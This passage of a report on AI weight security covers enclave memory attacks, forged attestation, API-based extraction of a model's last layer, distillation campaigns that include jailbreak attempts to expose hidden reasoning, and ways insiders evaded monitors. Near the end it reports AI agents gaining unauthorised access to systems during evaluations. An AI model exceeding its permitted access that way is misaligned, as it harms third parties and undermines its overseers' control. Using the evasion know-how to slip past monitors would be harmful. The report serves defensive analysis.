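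KU Leuven, the Belgian university where much of the team works, put the interposer's cost below 50 euros. The device works only with DDR4, although the researchers thought a more advanced one might handle DDR5. SecurityWeek reported that the attacker needs only brief access to the server. On Intel's SGX, the team could read any protected memory as plain text, which would include the weights of a model running there. On fully updated AMD machines, they broke attestation again.

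The attack also threatens monitors. Suppose the byte counter from the introduction runs in an enclave and keeps its total in encrypted memory. If someone restores the ciphertext from an hour ago, the counter loses an hour of traffic, because the old ciphertext still decrypts correctly and encryption alone can't show that a value is out of date.

AMD released no fix this time. Intel didn't issue a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) but pointed out that some newer Xeon server processors have an integrity mode that adds protection against aliases.

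### WireTap and TEE.fail only listen

Integrity checks detect changes to memory, so they don't stop an attacker who only reads it. WireTap, which became public at about the same time as Battering RAM, uses an interposer that only records memory traffic. Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built the interposer for DDR4 from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They watched SGX sign a report and recovered its attestation key from the repeating ciphertexts. This took less than 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Intel again called the attack out of scope.

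Battering RAM and WireTap attacked servers with older Xeon processors and DDR4 memory. On 28 October 2025, members of the WireTap team published TEE.fail (Chuang et al.). TEE.fail attacks DDR5 machines with recent Intel and AMD processors, again for under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, and a data centre operator has both.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the provisioning key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. AMD's newest processors had a feature called ciphertext hiding, which prevents software on the host from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. AMD added it in response to earlier software attacks, and it does not stop someone from reading the data on the wires between the processor and memory. On these AMD processors, the team recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography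 library, while it ran in a protected virtual machine. They did not report extracting AMD's attestation key in this way.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position, and in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD ruled out any mitigation.

### One stolen key, many false machines

An Intel provisioning key is used to certify other keys, so anyone who holds one can create new attestation keys and sign any report with them. If the owner of the example model receives such a report from an ordinary computer without an enclave, the signature still traces back to Intel, the firmware is listed as current, and the hash matches the approved code. The owner then sends the decryption key for the weights, and the computer's operator can decrypt all 2 terabytes.

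The GPU's attestation doesn't prevent this. Chuang and colleagues took an Nvidia report from a different computer and presented it as their own. The report was genuine, but the owner relied on software that was supposed to be protected, and wasn't, to confirm that the GPU belonged to the same machine. The team passed Nvidia's attestation while running a chatbot interface without any protection.

An attacker can also make a false machine appear to run an approved monitor. Chuang and colleagues found a comparable problem in BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could use secret information to trade ahead of customers undetected.

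An attacker can do all of this without entering the developer's data centre, by buying a server, extracting its key at home and using the key to pose as a machine somewhere else. An owner who accepts every genuine Intel processor therefore depends on the key of every such processor in the world staying secret. Suppose there are a million of them, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of having had its key extracted. The chance that at least one key has been extracted is over 99.99 percent. If the owner accepts only 500 listed machines with the same individual risk, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent.

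### Whether physical attacks count

AMD excludes physical attacks from its published threat model for SEV-SNP, and its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gave this as the reason for leaving Battering RAM unfixed. Intel says it stated the limits of its server encryption in 2021, including the lack of integrity and replay protection against physical attackers. It advises customers to understand how well the machines they trust are guarded.

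Chuang and colleagues reply that many services use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator. Schneier writes that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that enclaves are marketed as a way to lock out the cloud provider, but the provider has physical access to the servers. A threat model that excludes anyone who can open a server therefore omits much of what customers were worried about. The manufacturers did publish their limits, so customers who ignored them have little cause for complaint. BadRAM also showed that the boundary between physical and software attacks is not very sharp.

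Quite a few people can open a server in a rented data centre. Battering RAM lists dishonest cloud employees, technicians and law enforcement as possible attackers, along with anyone who could alter memory modules during manufacture or shipping. KU Leuven adds large-scale government surveillance and says the attack leaves no trace. The developer renting the server usually can't open it to check for an interposer.

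At these prices, the cost of the device does not deter any of RAND's classes of attacker. The remaining obstacle is getting physical access to the machine, so the SL5 draft's guarded rooms and two-person rule matter even for servers with enclaves. An enclave is still useful in such a building because it can stop an intruder who has taken over the operating system remotely.

### Proving who manages a machine

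A real repair would need new hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Sakurai judged in *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) that waiting for a robust hardware fix was still unrealistic.

Defenders have turned to proving which organisation manages a machine. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors. The weights' owner runs the normal attestation, then checks that the number in the report is also in one of these certificates. A key stolen from another machine fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties it to that machine's number. On an Intel TDX server, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

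Intel has proposed a similar scheme, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its processors. AMD can supply registered cloud companies with signing keys. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and may send members to see a machine in person before listing it.

These schemes address an attacker who has a server at home, but not a technician inside the approved data centre, a case that Sakurai excludes from the threat model. The customer must therefore still trust the operator, at least to control physical access, although enclaves were supposed to make that trust unnecessary. This may be acceptable with a large cloud company whose staff are unlikely to collude with a thief, but it is less so if the thief is an intelligence service that can compel the company to help.

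### A software attack on AMD's root secret

A list of approved machines has a further weakness if an intruder can extract a key over the network. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted a key this way from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP is meant to withstand an attacker like theirs, who controls all the ordinary software on the host and can replace its firmware.

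AMD had designed the system so that a flaw in old firmware would not endanger newer versions. Each chip contains a root secret, and the chip derives a secret for every firmware version by repeated hashing. In simplified form:

secret(v − 1) = hash(secret(v))

The chain starts from the root secret at version 255 and runs downwards. Someone who steals the secret for version 9 can calculate those for versions 8 and below, but can't reverse the hash to get the secret for version 10. An owner who requires version 10 should therefore be safe from anyone who has broken version 9.

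The protection fails if the root secret leaks, because every other secret is derived from it. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, without technical details, to run their own code under outdated firmware. They could then obtain the root secret because AMD had blocked reads of the chip's permanent settings but had not properly blocked writes. With the root secret, they could sign a valid report for any firmware version. The special keys that AMD supplies to cloud companies have the same weakness, because the chip receives them over a channel protected by the derived secrets.

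An intruder who has taken over an approved Milan server could thus imitate a machine on the owner's list without touching it. Shen and Qin demonstrated this only on Milan, so a developer can remove that generation from the list. They reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April 2026, and AMD published a security notice about the first.

### Encrypted traffic and the age of a model

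The mathematics of encryption could fail too. The American warnings about this, mentioned earlier, came in two texts on 2 December 2026. In one, a joint statement, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies' discoveries affected some encryption in current use but were not "an immediate and widespread threat" to it, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026).

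The NSA's separate release was much more urgent. In it, the agency told owners, operators and suppliers of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers. This is compatible with the joint statement, which is about the danger today, because the NSA was addressing people whose secrets and equipment have to last for many years. In its guidance, the NSA lists methods to remove, none of which it had approved for those networks, but doesn't say that anyone has broken them.

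Outsiders can't assess the discoveries because the NSA named neither the companies nor the affected algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*). Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced that unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said it would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical. Nobody has confirmed that the official warnings refer to this result, and the NSA's guidance leaves both standards unchanged. The NSA also wants systems that can switch quickly to another algorithm, which seems sensible since researchers are studying the replacements too.

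The NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Weights are an obvious target because one recording of a transfer between data centres could contain the entire example model. Improving the encryption later won't protect a transfer that has already been recorded.

But the recording is useful only if the thief can decrypt it while the model is still worth having. American agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption. A thief who couldn't decrypt a 2026 recording until then would get a nine-year-old model, and GPT-2, now seven years old, is already far too weak to be worth stealing. If the thief could decrypt the recording in 2027, the theft would be far more serious. Some abilities, such as detailed help with biological weapons, may also stay dangerous after they stop being profitable, and users' private conversations can remain sensitive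 for decades.

A developer can avoid part of the problem by not sending the weights over a network. The SL5 draft requires large transfers between sites to travel on encrypted drives, which gives an eavesdropper no traffic to record. The protection depends on keeping the drive from going missing and not sending its key over a connection the eavesdropper can later decrypt.

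## Copying a model through its public interface

Securing a model's weights may not protect its abilities, because outsiders can learn about the model from its answers without breaking into a server. Researchers have calculated a small part of some models' weights from numbers returned with the answers. According to American developers, competing companies have also trained their own models on the text of the answers, a method called distillation.

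### How scores reveal the last layer

Customers' software sends requests to a model through an API, an interface that lets programs communicate. In early 2024, some companies' APIs returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens along with each answer. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used these probabilities to recover the last layer of commercial models.

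Just before a language model picks a token, the result of all its earlier layers is a list of numbers called the hidden vector. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix W to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W × hidden vector

W has one row for each token and one column for each number in the hidden vector. The number of columns, called the hidden width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's first Llama models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden widths between 4,096 and 8,192.

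Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of 2, where the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores of the four tokens (visible) |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) |
| Second | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) |
| Third | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) |

The attacker sees only the last column. The third list of scores is the first plus twice the second. Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, because two hidden numbers determine all four scores. The attacker concludes that the hidden width is 2.

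The same method works on a real model if the attacker collects more lists than the hidden width. Because of rounding errors, no list is an exact combination of the others, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where the new information in the lists suddenly shrinks to the size of a rounding error. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden width of 2,048, they measured 2,047. They were off by at most one on five of six open models. On the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they measured 757 instead of 768 and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

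The lists also reveal most of W. The first two lists, written side by side as columns, form a matrix with the rows (3, 1), (1, 2), (4, 3) and (5, 0). This matrix is W × G, where G is the 2-by-2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden vectors. The attacker can't work out G from the scores, because a model with the last layer W × G and correspondingly altered hidden vectors would produce the same scores. The attack therefore recovers the layer only up to a linear transformation. Shlegeris's proposal to keep changing the weights without changing the model's behaviour also relies on the fact that different weights can produce the same outputs.

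### What the attack cost and how providers replied

No commercial API that the team knew of reported all the scores. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the top five tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. The team could raise four tokens at a time into the top five, read their scores relative to a fifth token, and repeat this for the rest of the vocabulary.

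With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the team not to publish the last two. The team extracted the whole layer only from ada and babbage, then deleted the data. The paper's abstract gives a cost of under $2,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, which fits only the instruct version.

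The attack recovers only a small part of a model. If the example model had a hidden width of 10,000 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its last layer would hold a billion weights, or 0.1 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers below, because the attack's simple algebra doesn't apply to their non-linear steps. They also saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. But competitors can use the hidden width as a hint about the model's total size, which developers often keep secret.

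OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. One change that Carlini and colleagues proposed was to refuse any request that uses logit bias and log-probabilities together, but they had already worked out how an attacker would adapt. Without log-probabilities, an attacker can measure how much logit bias a token needs before the model chooses it. Their best version of this took 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 for the original attack, so hiding the probabilities means the attack requires more requests but doesn't stop it. Removing logit bias does stop it, since every version in the paper depends on that feature, and a developer could still let customers ban particular tokens.

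Each restriction also limits honest customers, who use logit bias, for example, to control the form of an answer. Keeping the flaw secret would not have helped for long, because Finlayson and colleagues discovered it independently at about the same time. Withholding probabilities altogether, as Anthropic does, also makes it harder to smuggle data out in answers.

### Training a rival on the answers

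In distillation, a developer collects the answers of a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to produce similar answers. The student has its own weights, which may have a completely different layout from the teacher's. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. Disputes arise when a company distils somebody else's model against the owner's terms.

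An egress limit doesn't prevent this kind of copying. Anthropic attributes 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, more than to any other company. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would come to about 300 gigabytes of text, less than a quarter of what the hypothetical service with 100 million users sends out in a day. Inference verification doesn't prevent it either, because the approved model generated every answer, so every answer would pass a replay.

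American developers have complained about distillation since early 2025. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's app became popular that year, OpenAI said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of it, as Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* recalls. The first detailed figures came in February 2026 with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company reported over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, by three Chinese laboratories. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven. These are the company's own counts of exchanges:

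| Laboratory | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
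| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | |

The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, also has no count. The periods differ so much that the figures don't show which company was most active on a typical day.

On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse six Chinese companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI) of sending millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024 and collecting billions of tokens in reply. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Anthropic's September report names all of these companies except StepFun, and also names Xiaomi and SenseTime, which are not in the advisory.

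### From account bans to pools of accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. It blocks access from the region and bans accounts that get around the block. This assumes that a customer's account is evidence of who is using it.

The laboratories got access through resellers, often called transfer stations, which run large numbers of accounts under false identities and sometimes with stolen API keys. Anthropic reported in February that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Banning one account achieves little against such a network. Anthropic reported in September that after it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the company quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

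Spreading requests over enough accounts also defeats per-account limits. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day. Each account averaged roughly 850, or one every 100 seconds day and night, which a monitor can easily spot. Moonshot's traffic was far less conspicuous. Anthropic says Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, an average of fewer than six a day per account, which is less than a keen private user sends.

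The defenders therefore began to look for patterns across accounts. A single request for careful data analysis is innocent, but Anthropic treats tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts as a warning sign. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing can also link accounts. The company tries to trace a whole network to one organisation before acting, so that it can ban the accounts together. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory, such as round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their maximum immediately.

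A single developer still sees only part of a campaign, because the distillers also divide their requests among developers, cloud companies and other intermediaries. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and the three agencies want companies to compare such evidence routinely. This reduces privacy. Carlini and colleagues had already warned, when discussing their own attack, that catching someone who uses many accounts requires pooling all users' queries.

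Some of the laboratories' methods make even this kind of detection difficult. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Real customers ask about many different things, so their requests lack the repetitive structure that reveals a purpose-built campaign. Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which doesn't require a Claude account.

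### Hiding the reasoning

The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before the final answer, is the most valuable material for a distiller because it gives the student model worked solutions to learn from. Anthropic therefore shows customers a summary and keeps the full reasoning encrypted.

The laboratories responded by trying to make Claude write the reasoning out again in its answers. One of them sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Anthropic's protections stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Blocking 99 percent of the techniques would still have left about 120 that worked. Nasr and colleagues attacked the 12 published defences in much the same way, though not on a live service.

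Anthropic then noticed that attackers often edited earlier parts of a conversation to expose the model's hidden reasoning. With its model Claude Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from making such edits. The restriction doesn't cover older accounts, so they may be more attractive to resellers.

Protecting one model can also lead attackers to target another. Anthropic says Zhipu first tried to distil the hacking abilities of Claude Fable and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which they considered less well protected.

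The three agencies recommend a more aggressive measure: making answers to suspected distillers slightly worse. A developer could vary the style, shorten the reasoning or quietly pass the request to a weaker model. This costs the developer little, and the distiller may waste money training on poor data. But the agencies say the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. A distiller who finds that one pool of accounts gets worse answers can stop using it.

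Honest customers are less likely to run such checks. If a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent screens 100 million users, it flags 100,000 innocent ones, about four times the number of fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report. Customers who are banned by mistake will soon complain, but those who are given worse answers without being told may rely on them for months. Degrading answers protects the model's confidentiality at the expense of the service's integrity, so it is only reasonable when the evidence against an account is strong. Requiring suspicious customers to prove their identity, which Anthropic also does, at least gives honest ones a chance to object.

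### How much a student learns

Anthropic says its own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says that distillation can help a model acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning helps with almost everything. The teacher's safeguards do not carry over. These claims are plausible, but the September report gives no figures for the gains and doesn't describe the experiments, so outsiders can't tell how closely the students matched their teacher.

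Other American officials have been more cautious about the result. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of American models but are similar models that their makers can sell for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The three agencies say that distillation considerably shortens development and reduces its cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data, but they don't estimate that cost.

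None of this shows how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the collected answers, and only the accused companies could do that with the real models and data. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much distillation helped, because an exchange can be a one-line question or a long programming task, and the laboratories did not use all of them to copy Claude's answers. Alibaba and Zhipu also had Claude help build their training systems, and Zhipu used it to grade other models' work, all of which an engineer could have done more slowly.

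### Whose counts these are

Nearly all the figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter and advocates restrictions on chip exports to China. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some of the February cases, confirmation from other companies. In February it reported that data attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such a match would be strong evidence, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

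Anthropic's totals also differ between documents. In a June letter, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September report gives 151 million exchanges for May to July and doesn't explain the difference. Traffic may have grown after the letter, or Anthropic may have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

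The advisory adds the authority of three government agencies, but it is unclear how much of their evidence is independent of the companies. It also contains at least one chronological error, listing GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The advisory says Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign names only Opus models.

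China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and a pretext for "industrial monopoly", according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Moonshot declined to comment. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The expert they quote criticizing Anthropic used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

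Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the ministry also defended distillation as a neutral method that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese firms. Its complaint about double standards has some basis, since Engadget notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train models at his company xAI. But this doesn't answer the allegation that the laboratories used false identities and stolen keys, or that they passed on their customers' data without telling those customers.

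Some American commentators think technical measures have reached their limit. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the industry's defences have not been enough and proposes export restrictions and financial sanctions that tighten in stages. In the newsletter article *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the US government's plans from that spring would frighten the Chinese laboratories.

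### Whether distillation is a failure of weight security

RAND includes mimicry of the weights in its threat model and counts copying through the public interface among its 38 attack vectors. By that standard, a developer who can't stop distillation has a gap in its defences. But none of these campaigns took the weights themselves. A company could keep every copy of the weights secure and still lose much of the model's value to customers who copy its behaviour through the interface.

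Weight theft and distillation differ enough to need separate defences. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, including abilities that nobody has yet thought to ask about. A distiller has to choose the questions, collect the answers and pay for the training, and will probably end up with a weaker model. The victim can also interrupt a distillation campaign partway through. Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, although MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that Claude model's release. An owner who discovers a weight theft partway through can stop the rest of the transfer, but nobody can degrade a stolen copy once it is complete.

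Protecting a model against distillation means controlling who may use it and what its answers contain. The strictest control is not to sell access. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public can't use. A company that earns its revenue by selling access can hardly withhold all its models, so it has to use monitors to identify distillers among its paying customers, and the distillers are testing those monitors too.

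## Incidents that monitoring caught late

In several incidents made public since 2024, the owners of valuable AI systems took between nine days and 19 months to discover misuse. Organisations that give staff, contractors or customers access to such systems usually assume that misuse will be noticeable, perhaps as an unusual bill, a burst of traffic or a confidential file leaving the network.

### A stolen key at METR

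In March 2026, someone stole an API key from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. An API key is a secret string of characters that identifies a customer's account, so anyone who has it can use a provider's models at the customer's expense. METR (2026) published a description of the theft in August.

A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, which held a key for publicly available models. Visitors were supposed to log in through Google, but a flaw in the software, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently switched off the login check. The server was open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it, took the key and set up a way to get back in. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to run up about $600,000 in model usage.

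METR didn't get a bill for this, because the models' developer had given it free credits. For the same reason, the spending had no cap, and at the time METR couldn't set a limit on such a key. Its staff were used to evaluations that consume enormous numbers of tokens and to strange error messages from providers, including spurious warnings of overuse. METR's internal dashboard also didn't show every user when a provider was refusing requests for exceeding its limits. Eventually the staff realised that the extra use didn't come from any evaluation and traced it to the researcher's server.

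The average loss was

$600,000 ÷ 21 days ≈ $28,600 a day

Whether such a sum stands out depends on how much legitimate use varies from day to day. Suppose that METR's daily use follows a bell curve and that an alarm sounds when a day's total is more than three standard deviations above the average, which happens on about one in 740 days without theft. If the standard deviation were $9,500, the theft would raise an average day's total to the threshold, so the alarm would sound on about half the days. If the standard deviation were about $25,000, the thief would have an even chance of going three weeks without an alarm.

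Daily spending could well vary by that much at an organisation that runs huge evaluations on some days and none on others, but METR has not published its daily figures. It added spending alerts only after the theft, so the thief probably had none to evade.

The same kind of theft is obvious when the victim's usual bill is small. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* describes three developers in Mexico who normally spent about $6 a day on Google's models. Someone with their key then spent an average of $41,000 a day for two days. An alarm set at ten times their normal daily spending would have gone off within about two minutes if Google had reported the charges immediately.

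METR cut off the researcher's access, replaced every key on the server and had Calif, a security company, check its findings. It tightened its rules on keeping METR's keys on personal machines, and its researchers now need a security review before they put an application on the public internet. It also worked to get rid of uninformative alerts. The damage was limited because METR already kept unreleased models and its partners' secrets behind internal barriers, and this researcher had no access to them.

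### An exposed database

In early May, someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for flaws and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords.

At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through a public website, and a bug made unpublished evaluation data readable. The database was supposed to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but METR had included some sensitive data by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service offline and paid a reward.

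The hackers had tried in passing to get in through this service. METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read anything that wasn't public, but this conclusion assumes that nobody changed or deleted the records. Soon after the tip, METR had switched off the service and nearly everything else it offered publicly, then restored the service a few days later without noticing the bug. It now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one should not expose the other.

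### Contractors outside their assigned work

In April 2026, Anthropic also learned of misuse from an outside tip. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and correct a model's answers, had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August Risk Report. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The contractors did not take model weights, reach customers' data or break into Anthropic's core networks.

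Anthropic contained the misuse within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The company now writes that its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The same platforms had a larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use stopped their biological filters from blocking anything. It also stopped the system from recording what the filters flagged, so Anthropic had no list of flagged exchanges to review later. About 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. The setting may not explain why Anthropic missed the contractors, since a filter for dangerous biology doesn't check whether people are doing their assigned work.

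Anthropic therefore had a model read every message that people had sent on the platforms. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate tests of the models' safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. People read just these 92 transcripts, so the result is reassuring only if the model flagged the right ones. Anthropic thinks the discovery makes it more likely that other, similar gaps exist.

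Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. One reason, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, is that intruders have used customers' stolen keys and accounts to attack those same customers, and that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests.

That month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members of an online forum were using Mythos Preview through a vendor, with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor. The two accounts resemble each other but may describe separate incidents.

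### Nineteen months at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer, and his job required access to confidential information. RAND's scale covers insiders like him from SL3 upwards. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, he uploaded Google's trade secrets to his personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

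The file count rose from more than 500 in the first indictment to more than 1,000 in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* in February 2025. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that combines thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training models. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

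Google had data-loss prevention software, which watches for confidential material leaving the network. Prosecutors said Ding evaded it by copying text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and uploading the notes as PDF files.

Counting bytes would not have helped either. At trial, prosecutors put the total at more than 2,000 pages, or about six a day over the whole period. As plain text, that is roughly 10 megabytes, which could leave in ten seconds under the limit of 1 megabyte a second in the earlier example.

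Ding also had another employee scan his badge into Google's entry system on three days in December 2023, so that he seemed to be at work in the United States while he was in China.

Google uncovered the theft after learning, in the last days of 2023, that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up at an investor conference in Beijing that November, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024), which cites the indictment. Security staff then checked the camera footage and discovered the trick with the badge. NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets* (2025) adds that Google became alarmed after Ding uploaded more files in December, so a monitor may have contributed to the discovery. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits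 the company with detecting the theft, but by then 19 months had passed since the first upload. Ding had also copied the material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024 and arrested him in March. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit.

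On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000, and he is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In its statement after the arrest, Google mentioned its investigation and its report to the police, but no change to its monitoring.

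### How the delays compare

Two incidents from 2026 involve AI systems rather than people. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The intrusion took place from 11 to 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and it published a statement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

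That disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own evaluations, and it found three cases of unauthorised access by its models. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the cases dated back to April. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

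| Incident | What the intruder or insider got | Delay before the owner knew | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2026 | $600,000 of model use | about three weeks | staff noticed unexplained use |
| METR, May 2026 | nothing, as far as METR can tell | not published | an outside tip and an independent researcher |
| Anthropic's contractors | use of models outside their work | several weeks | an outside tip |
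| Linwei Ding | over 1,000 files | 19 months | his appearance at a conference |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | access to another company's systems | seven to nine days | investigation after the intrusion |
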